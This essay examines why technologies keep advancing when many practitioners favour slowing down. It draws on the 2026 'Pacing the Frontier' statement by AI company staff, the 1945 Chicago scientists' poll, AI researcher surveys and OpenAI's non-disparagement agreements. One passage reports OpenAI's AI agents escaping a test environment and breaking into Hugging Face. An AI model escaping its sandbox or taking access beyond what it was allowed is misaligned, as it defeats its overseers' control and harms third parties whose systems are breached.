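# Why technologies advance when many of their practitioners favour slowing down

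## What it means to favour a pause, and how opinion can part from outcome

Scientists and engineers have at times wanted to slow the technology they were paid to build, and the work has usually continued. In July 2026, for instance, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable AI models) signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI progress. OpenAI's chief scientist was among the signatories, and in early September the company released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra.

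This may not be a contradiction, because the signers wanted the option of slowing down later. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked no company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause. Yet ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story from the same day, described them as urging the government to slow AI development outright. Readers of the two stories would get different ideas of what AI researchers want, so words like "pause" and "slowdown" need to be used carefully.

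### Pause, slowdown, moratorium, ban

A practitioner is someone paid to research, design or build the technology. The July signers were employees, a slightly wider group. Jack Clark, who heads public benefit at the AI company Anthropic, signed alongside people who train its models.

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of work. A slowdown, which AI companies in 2026 mostly call pacing, means deliberately slowing progress without stopping the work. A moratorium is a pause that a field's members, a funder or a state publicly declares for the whole field. A ban prohibits the work and sets no date or condition for resuming it.

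People often support one of these and reject a similar one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a slowdown but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, then argued for slowing down enough to steer safely. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) criticised the best-known proposal for a moratorium, a 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training its largest models for at least six months. He wrote that the idea had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

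One company can also pause without a moratorium. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An engineer could agree with that pause and still oppose a moratorium, which would also require companies that had suffered no breach to stop.

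People can support a moratorium without supporting a ban. Matthijs Maas observed in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that longtermists, the thinkers most concerned with humanity's distant future, were among the first to warn that AI could be catastrophic, but have generally held that people should build advanced AI eventually. Someone with that view can support a very long delay and still vote against a ban. The US senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wants both a forced pause and a law against the most advanced AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

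Support for a pause can also be conditional, usually on rivals pausing too. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes a June 2026 publication by Anthropic as a call for a globally coordinated agreement to pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models. The words "globally coordinated" matter because the company had not offered to stop on its own. Amodei later said that even a slowdown had a limit, since democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's.

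### Research, building and use

A pause also has to apply to something, whether research (finding out how to do something), building (making the working device or system) or use. One can easily happen without another. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a nuclear weapon some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but in Maas's account it was never built, so there was research without building. In 2026 the US government restricted use through export controls, and Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for several weeks to comply. Suspending access does not by itself prevent a company from training the next model.

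With AI, the boundary between use and research has started to blur. By June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code in its own codebase. Such a company could withhold a model from the public but keep using it internally, which would slow its customers without slowing its research. The July signers had this in mind when they asked for tools to pace "automated AI development", and Amodei's November proposals for legislation include a separate speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. AI researchers who are asked in a survey whether they favour "a pause in AI" will therefore have different kinds of pause in mind.

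### The steps between a view and an outcome

Even if most practitioners in a field favour a specific kind of slowdown, they still have to say so, act on it at work, have the power to decide or persuade those who do, deal with rivals, and win over buyers and funders. Failure at any of these steps can prevent a slowdown, and apparent support for one may not be sincere in the first place.

The starting point is private preference, meaning what a person would choose if nobody could see or punish the choice. Even when most people share a worry, they can disagree about the remedy, leaving no majority for any one option. The July signers agreed on asking for tools, but their personal comments ranged from wanting better coordination to the view of Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, that humanity must slow the race to survive.

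A majority can stay hidden when its members keep quiet and each takes the others' silence for disagreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the statement's signatory list from the day of publication, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. But people can also publicly overstate how much they want a pause. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing safety in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits.

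Practitioners can refuse work or resign one at a time, but their employer gives the job to others. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described two people at Anthropic who had similar views of the danger but acted differently. Jacob Coxon left, saying that the company was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science there, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, but said that Anthropic was trying its best.

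A decision right is the formal power to start, stop or fund a programme. Most of the people who build a technology may lack this right, and those who hold it can overrule them. In AI, this imbalance explains less than one might expect. On 12 September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours of its publication. If they meant it, people at the top of the companies wanted roughly what the July signers wanted, and the obstacle was something other than who held the decision rights.

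An organisation whose leaders and staff would all like to slow down can carry on because it expects a competitor to take its place if it does. Gao wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Governments reason in the same way. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause," because the Chinese would not.

Buyers and funders who depend on a technology can insist on delivery or take their money to a supplier that has not slowed down. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the autumn's pledges unsettled some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

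The people who control decisions and funding can also end work that practitioners would have continued. In the early 1990s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the funds to more applied computing. The researchers on it had presumably hoped to go on. Whether a programme continues or is cancelled is therefore poor evidence of whether its practitioners had doubts.

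### Three explanations to test

There may be little gap between what practitioners want and what happens, because they are divided or want a pause only under certain conditions. The release of GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation reasonably well. Amodei's definition of pacing allows new models as long as companies take adequate time to make them safe, and the tools for slowing everyone at once, which the July signers made their condition, did not yet exist.

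Another possibility is that there is a gap between opinion and outcome, and institutions block what the majority wants. Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This suggests he was not content with the pace. Anthropic's strategy also gives reason to suspect such a gap. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company is racing to superintelligence to pull its competitors towards better safety practices, and that this leads them to race as well. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

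The outcome may also differ from what practitioners favour because those who overruled them had good reasons. Practitioners know best what their systems can do, but that does not make them authorities on foreign governments. An elected government also has a better claim than they do to weigh earlier cures for disease against a risk of disaster. If Amodei is right about 2023, the laboratories that ignored the open letter lost little by doing so, though he ran one of the companies that would have had to stop.

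Evidence can help to choose between these explanations. If support for a pause collapses when survey respondents learn what kind of pause is meant and that rivals would carry on, there was never much of a gap between opinion and outcome. If work slows after an obstacle to pausing is removed, such as when a treaty binds rivals, that obstacle had probably been holding the majority back. Whether the people who overruled practitioners were right depends on facts that opinion surveys can't establish, such as whether the feared rival existed and whether the benefits arrived. More than one explanation can apply to the same case. For example, practitioners may want a pause only if a rival joins, and the rival may be real.

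### Institutional momentum and technological determinism

Institutional momentum is the tendency of a programme to continue because of its budgets, contracts, equipment, careers and rules, whatever its members now think. It is related to but narrower than what the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum. A writer for The Society Pages traced technological momentum to material commitments in factories and emotional commitments in careers.

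Technological determinism is the much stronger claim that nobody can change a technology's course. The essay *Momentum* describes determinists as seeing technology as a kind of fate that people produce but cannot control. Momentum only makes changing course harder. Cancelling a contract may carry a penalty and closing a laboratory puts people out of work, but someone with the authority to do these things can still choose to do them.

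The historical record offers little support for this strong form of determinism. Writing for Verfassungsblog, Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered, most of which they gave up. Maas cautions that some abandoned technologies looked unworkable or too costly to the people who dropped them, so giving them up did not require much restraint. Maas also notes that AI lacks some of the features that seem to have made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long development period with uncertain returns and nothing to sell along the way.

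Allan Dafoe, who studied determinism as an academic before joining Google DeepMind, takes a position in between. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he granted the critics of determinism that a new technology only creates an option, but added that military and economic competition then forces people to take it. His main example is Japan, which by his account was able to give up firearms for roughly 200 years while stronger powers left it alone, but had to reverse course after American steamships arrived in 1853.

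Dafoe also thinks people often overstate how far early investments lock a technology into one path, which is a reason not to attribute every programme's continuation to momentum. Momentum builds up within a programme, so it needs a different remedy from outside competition. An agreement among rivals would ease the competition but leave every existing contract in force.

Determinism can matter even where it is false. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who pointed out that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences. Bessent's remark about China was a forecast of what a rival would do, so it was not strictly determinism. But it could have much the same effect if it kept officials from finding out whether China would agree to slow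 down.

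## What polls and petitions show about practitioners' views

Before looking for what stops practitioners from slowing a technology down, it makes sense to check how many of them want to, but this is hard to find out. Pollsters have seldom asked the people who build a technology whether it should stop, and answers to similar questions have depended heavily on the wording. Petition organisers count the people who sign but learn almost nothing about everyone else.

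### The Chicago poll of July 1945

An early poll of practitioners took place in July 1945 at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to poll its scientists on what to do with the weapon. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported that he took extracts from a letter from Compton to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff. Each voter picked one of five options and put its number in an envelope.

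Daniels collected 150 ballots. He left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and estimated that about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff had voted. Ptak (2008), a dealer in old science books, put the number of scientists at roughly 250.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way would best bring about a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
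| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Demonstrate the weapon in the United States in front of Japanese representatives, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the weapon publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the development of the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

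The second option won easily, but Daniels did not define "military demonstration". It could have meant exploding a bomb over empty ground where Japanese officers would see it. It could also have meant dropping one on a military base, which would have killed people, and many supporters of the first option might have accepted that. The share of voters who wanted to begin by attacking Japan was 15% if the demonstration meant bombing empty ground and 61% if it meant bombing a base.

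People on both sides of the argument over Hiroshima can therefore find a large majority in the same table. A critic of the bombing can add options 2, 3 and 4 and report that 83% wanted some kind of demonstration. A defender can add options 1, 2 and 3 and report that 87% would accept full military use, either at once or if Japan still refused to surrender. Gizmodo quoted Ptak's observation that people seemed able to stretch the results to suit their own views.

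None of the five options involved stopping work on the bomb, so the ballot can't show how many scientists favoured a pause. Even the fifth option, the most restrictive, had development continuing in secret. The ballot is good evidence that most of these scientists wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb, since options 2 and 3 together took 72% of the vote. *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), which the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues addressed to the president that month, also concerned the use of the bomb against Japan.

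The poll's sample, though, was better than most that pollsters have obtained since. Turnout was high, and the envelopes gave the voters some privacy. The main flaw was that the section chiefs decided whom to ask, and nobody recorded how they chose.

### How fast AI researchers wanted to go in 2023

AI researchers have been asked about pace more directly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Anyone could sign it, so its tens of thousands of signatures are weak evidence of how many of the people building AI agreed.

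AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is a much better guide. The Berkeley research group ran the survey seven months after the letter came out. It found 18,459 working email addresses for people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and offered them $50 to take part. Of these, 2,778 researchers, or 15%, responded.

Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, and 675 answered one about pace. AI Impacts asked them which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". Of the 675, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% "current speed", 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster".

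In total, 34.7% wanted slower progress and 38.4% wanted faster progress. With 675 respondents, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the sensible conclusion is that researchers were evenly split. As with the Chicago ballot, the results could be quoted selectively. "Somewhat slower" was the most popular single answer, but 65% of respondents did not want AI to slow down.

The instruction to assume that all projects would change speed together removes the usual reason for refusing to slow down, which is that rivals would carry on. Researchers who would support a slowdown only if rivals joined in could therefore have chosen "slower". If competition had been the main reason AI researchers did not slow down, a majority should have favoured slowing down in answer to this question. No majority did, and I know of no stronger evidence that, in 2023 at least, the gap between what AI researchers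 wanted and what happened was fairly small.

Worried researchers could also favour remedies other than slowing down. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the survey, that 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Many respondents seem to have wanted more safety work while AI progress continued at the same speed or faster. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. The general public was somewhat more worried about some harms. For example, 47% of the researchers rated AI-driven unemployment an important concern, compared with 50% and 68% in two public polls from the same year.

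### How far to trust the 2023 figures

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts wrote to replied. If the rest held different views, the result misstates the opinion of the whole group, an error pollsters call non-response bias. For a majority of everyone contacted to have favoured slower progress, about 53% of those who didn't reply would need to have favoured it, compared with 35% of those who did reply. That is possible, but it would be a big difference between two groups of researchers who had published at the same conferences.

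The bias may well run the other way. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people in AI safety were probably more likely to take part. There can't have been many of them, because only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. If all of those respondents wanted slower progress, excluding them would lower the share who wanted it from 35% to 27%. AI Impacts also described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they replied.

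The effect of wording is harder to deal with. AI Impacts asked in two ways when machines would outperform humans at every task. Respondents gave even odds of this happening within 17 years on one wording and within 34 on the other. Grace and her co-authors report only one wording of the question about pace. Asking people what would make them optimistic is also different from asking what companies should do, since a researcher might feel happier in a world where AI moved more slowly and still object to any policy that would slow it down.

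The phrase "current speed" is also out of date. It referred to the speed in 2023, when respondents expected automated research to be a long way off. As a group, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint). By July 2026, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were writing that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Someone content with the pace in 2023 could therefore want a slowdown in 2026 without having changed their mind about how fast AI should move.

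AI Impacts ran a newer wave of the same survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon", and they do not appear to have been published since. The 2023 figures are therefore best read as a record of respondents' views at the time.

### Surveys and interviews since then

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students. According to The Decoder, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. However, 82% thought the public should control any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, that private companies develop.

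At most 30% of these respondents supported the pause, close to the 35% who wanted slower progress in 2023. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the questions were quite different. A pause that lasts until safety mechanisms exist has no end date, and a person could reject it while supporting a six-month pause or a modest slowdown. AAAI also opened the survey to its whole community and let members choose whether to respond, which tends to favour people with strong opinions. Only about 90 respondents worked in corporate research, and nothing suggests that they were typical of people at frontier AI companies.

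Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when people should build AGI, a question closer to a choice of policy. The answers ranged from never, through "eventually, but not soon" and "soon, but not as fast as possible", to as fast as possible. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (10%). The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while the industry professionals were more divided. There were only about 10 safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and about 18 people from industry.

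In Field's survey, experts' preferred pace for AGI went with their views on whether people could control it. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. General concern about the risks was widely shared, with 77% of the whole sample agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

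The people closest to the frontier may hold different views from the wider field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies at the time and four had done so before. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised the fear that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, the worry that a slowdown would address most directly.

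Even so, the researchers disagreed about what to do. In interviews, they were split on whether to set red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Almost all of them favoured measures to make companies more transparent. One researcher at a frontier company said that checking compliance with red lines would be a nightmare. Another worried that a threshold chosen too early would needlessly ban useful progress. People who can't agree on when to trigger a strong response would probably also struggle to agree on when to pause development, although a red line is not the same as a pause.

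The 25 participants were not a random sample, and the interviewers make no claim about consensus. They had invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 came through personal networks and recommendations. The interviews do provide a plausible reason why surveys of conference authors could understate the worry inside the companies. Researchers at frontier companies said that they regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, which several participants attributed partly to believers leaving academia to join the companies. If so, the companies contain an unusually large number of people who expect AI to become extremely powerful, and that belief can make someone keener either to slow down or to build it first.

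### What the July 2026 signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* is the largest body of evidence about the views of people inside the frontier companies. The statement's signers say that AI could make the world dramatically better, though this is not guaranteed, and that automating AI research could push AI's capabilities beyond human understanding or control. They say society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with the risks, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

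The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and it has no start date, minimum length or list of work that should stop. Someone could sign it and still believe that the current pace was fine and that the tools would probably never be used. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI expressed a view close to this, writing that we may never need to use such a capacity but that building it was urgent. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, did not know whether or when slowing AI development would be necessary.

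Other signers wanted much more. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague of Carroll's, who posts as viemccoy, signed the same text but opposed a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause. Mowshowitz collected these comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and argued that the organisers intended this range of views. They separated preparing for a slowdown from slowing down, so people could sign without agreeing that the time had come. Mowshowitz thought this was the right choice because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signatures.

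That choice makes it harder to infer the signers' opinions from the list. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could be understood in two ways. An ordinary reader might think of AI models breaking out of their test environments, while a signer might have human extinction in mind. "Military demonstration" caused the same problem in 1945. People can endorse the same vague phrase but disagree once someone spells it out, so the total measures only agreement with the phrase. David Krueger, one of the researchers who ran the 2025 interviews, guessed in conversation with Nolan that many of the signers simply felt a general unease with several causes.

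The later statement shows more clearly than the March 2023 letter who was worried, but less clearly what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute's letter made a specific demand, but anyone could sign it. The same was true of the institute's later call for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that this call had more than 50,000 signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* came from the companies' own employees and made a far milder request.

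### How many signed

The plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July, the day it was published, lists 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The table compares the number of signatories from each company with the size of its workforce. The AI researcher Andrew Trask looked up the headcounts on LinkedIn that evening, and Mowshowitz reproduced them.

| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | LinkedIn headcount | Signers as a share of headcount |
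|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% | 10,219 (Google DeepMind only) | at most 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | not given | – |
| Others | 18 | 1.6% | not given | – |

Almost half of the signers worked for one company, Anthropic, whose employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. The percentage for Google is a maximum because the signers came from across the company, including its cloud business, while the headcount covers only Google DeepMind. Trask gave no figure for Meta, whose signers included a content producer and people from its virtual-reality division. LinkedIn headcounts are rough because they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date.

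These are shares of all employees, many of whom are not practitioners. The signers include a recruiter, an account executive and several people in sales, but the companies employ many more people in such roles, so the share among researchers and engineers could be a good deal higher. Even on generous assumptions, it is well short of a majority. If only half of Anthropic's staff did technical work and all its signers came from that half, about 19% of its technical staff would have signed.

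Employees who didn't sign were not necessarily opposed. Some will not have heard about the statement in time, and others may have agreed with the request but disliked petitions, or thought the text too weak to be worth signing. The low numbers can't be mostly due to the early date of the count. According to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. That was an increase of 17% in five days, which would raise Anthropic's share only to about 11% if the new signers came from the same companies in the same proportions. Mowshowitz thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and the signers did include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, so the statement had far more support at the top than the percentages suggest.

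Employees of these companies will sign a letter in very large numbers if they care enough about it. During OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to quit unless the board resigned. The forum comment *~700 out of ~770 OpenAI employees have signed the letter* put the share at about 90%. That letter concerned their own jobs and chief executive, and colleagues could see who had not signed, so there is little reason to expect a statement about international coordination to do as well. Still, the contrast with 3.2% makes it hard to argue that most staff stayed silent in July 2026 simply because staff petitions always go largely unsigned.

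OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the statement publicly, so their employees could sign it without defying their employer. At Anthropic, signing meant agreeing with the chief executive and several of the founders, which may explain some of the company's large share. People with very different attitudes towards their employer signed, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over the dangers of AI, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed.

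### How many favour slowing down

Many practitioners favour slowing down, if "many" means a substantial minority. Around a third of published AI researchers wanted slower progress in 2023. By 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies, including some of the most senior scientists in the field, wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown. There is no good evidence that a majority of practitioners has ever wanted AI to slow down straight away, and the Chicago ballot doesn't show that a majority wanted to stop work on the bomb.

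Opinion may have moved since 2023. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote when he signed that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder to find. If many of his colleagues have changed their minds in the same way, the old figures are too low. But one engineer's remark is weak evidence, and Peter Wildeford's impression was that the signers he talked to did not want a pause.

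A survey could settle much of this if it drew a random sample of technical staff at the frontier companies, guaranteed their anonymity and described a particular slowdown, including which work it covered and how long it lasted. It would tell half of the sample that rivals had agreed to the same terms and the other half that they had not. The difference in support between the two halves would show how much of it depended on rivals slowing down too. None of the surveys described here did this. AI Impacts came closest by telling all respondents to assume that all projects would change speed together, but it had no comparison group told that rivals would carry on.

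When only a third of a profession wants something, the lack of majority support is enough to explain why it doesn't happen, without a theory of institutional momentum or a collective action problem. Broad agreement that leads to no action is harder to explain. In AI, there is broad agreement that safety research deserves a higher priority, and both the staff and the leaders of rival companies have said they want the means to slow down together.

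## Why people who favour slowing down may not say so

Surveys and petitions record only what practitioners are willing to say, so they undercount support for slowing down if some who favour it keep quiet. Practitioners may also be wrong about one another's views.

### Hiding a view and misjudging other people's

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one wants. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes Kuran's definition, which is choosing to convey a preference that differs from one's private preference. An engineer who wants to pause a training run but tells a meeting that the schedule looks fine is falsifying a preference.

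Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early example from the psychologist Daniel Katz, who surveyed American college students around 1930. Most white fraternity members told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep them out. Those who had no objection thought they were in the minority.

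Preference falsification is misrepresenting one's own view, as when an engineer who knows that the whole team agrees with them lies to please a manager. Pluralistic ignorance is misjudging what others think, which can happen without anyone lying if people never discuss the pace of their work. The two often occur together, because people who hide a view they think is unpopular make it look even less popular. They need different remedies, since publishing a poll can correct a false belief but doesn't stop a manager from punishing dissent.

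### An experiment on student drinking

In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tested whether telling people about pluralistic ignorance changes their behaviour. They recruited 452 first-year students at Princeton. During the first week of classes, the students met in their residential groups, watched a seven-minute video of social scenes involving alcohol, and then talked for 20 minutes. In some groups, with 235 students in total, an older student explained that people at Princeton tended to overestimate how comfortable others were with campus drinking, and the group discussed why. The other 217 students discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol.

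Before the discussions, the students rated their own comfort with campus drinking at an average of 6.98 on an 11-point scale and the average student's at 7.76. Four to six months later, 143 of them reported how much they drank. Those who had learned about pluralistic ignorance averaged 3.10 drinks a week, 39% fewer than the others' 5.05. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .05). Schroeder and Prentice assigned whole residential groups to each kind of discussion. Students who live together influence one another, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value implies.

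By the follow-up, students rated their own comfort with drinking at 7.06 and estimated other people's at 7.31. This gap had narrowed about equally whichever discussion they had attended, so learning about pluralistic ignorance had not made students' estimates more accurate than the other students'. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that it had instead weakened the norm, so that students felt less pressure to drink once they knew that support for drinking was not universal. If AI researchers are similar, a few colleagues who voice doubts could make it easier for others to speak, even if nobody revises their guess about what the majority thinks.

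However, researchers have more to lose than first-year students do. Miller warns that people can still fear those who disagree with them even after learning that most people agree. White American parents in the 1950s who discovered that most of their white neighbours would let their children play with Black children might still not have allowed it themselves if a few neighbours objected. At a company, one disapproving manager could similarly deter researchers from speaking up.

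### How one person can stop a petition

People may stay silent even when they know each other's views, because each wants others to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defining a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to a petition.

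Suppose 100 employees are considering a petition for a slowdown. One will sign even if nobody else does, a second will sign once there is one signature, a third will sign once there are two, and so on up to a person who is waiting for the other 99. The first employee signs, which leads the second to sign. Their two signatures lead the third to sign, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

If the second employee's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first employee still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the petition ends with one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

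Granovetter wrote the general rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has signed by round t and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Signing stops when F(r) = r. In the altered group it stops at 1%, because only one person in 100 has a threshold of 1 or less.

Two groups can therefore hold nearly identical opinions, yet one produces a mass petition and the other stays nearly silent. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". This applies to successful petitions too, because the last person to sign in the first group was unwilling to do so until 99 others had.

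Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, so petitions are less fragile than this. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaced Granovetter's fixed rule with a probability of joining that rises as the number of participants approaches a person's threshold. At one setting, someone waiting for two signatures has about a 45% chance of signing when there is only one. With this small amount of randomness, most of the unpredictability disappeared, and whether a group acted depended more on how much its members wanted to. The effect was stronger in larger groups. A long silence at a company with thousands of employees is therefore better evidence of weak support than Granovetter's example suggests, though still far from proof. The model also takes thresholds as given, but an employer can raise everyone's at once by making it riskier to speak.

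### What it cost to speak at OpenAI

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms OpenAI had put to departing employees. They barred former staff from criticising the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to Vox's report as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

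Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo noted that his signature was reportedly on some of the documents containing it. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and to release former staff from it, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that outsiders could not check whether everyone had received the letter, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

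Because the agreements were secret, they could easily produce pluralistic ignorance. When a researcher left without criticising OpenAI, former colleagues could not tell whether the researcher was content or had agreed not to criticise the company. The terms restricted criticism of OpenAI and did not directly stop anyone from favouring a slowdown, but it is hard to argue that the leading companies are moving too fast without criticising any of them.

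Twelve days after OpenAI's letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven had left OpenAI and four still worked there, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Employees Warn of Advanced AI Dangers* (2024). All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risk, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

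They did not ask for a pause or a slowdown. The letter is good evidence that some staff felt unable to speak freely, but it can't show how many would have called for slower progress if they had felt able to. By July 2026 OpenAI employees were signing *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names, with the company's public support. The threshold model predicts more signatures once speaking becomes safer. But two years of rapid progress may also have changed people's minds, and the two texts contain different requests.

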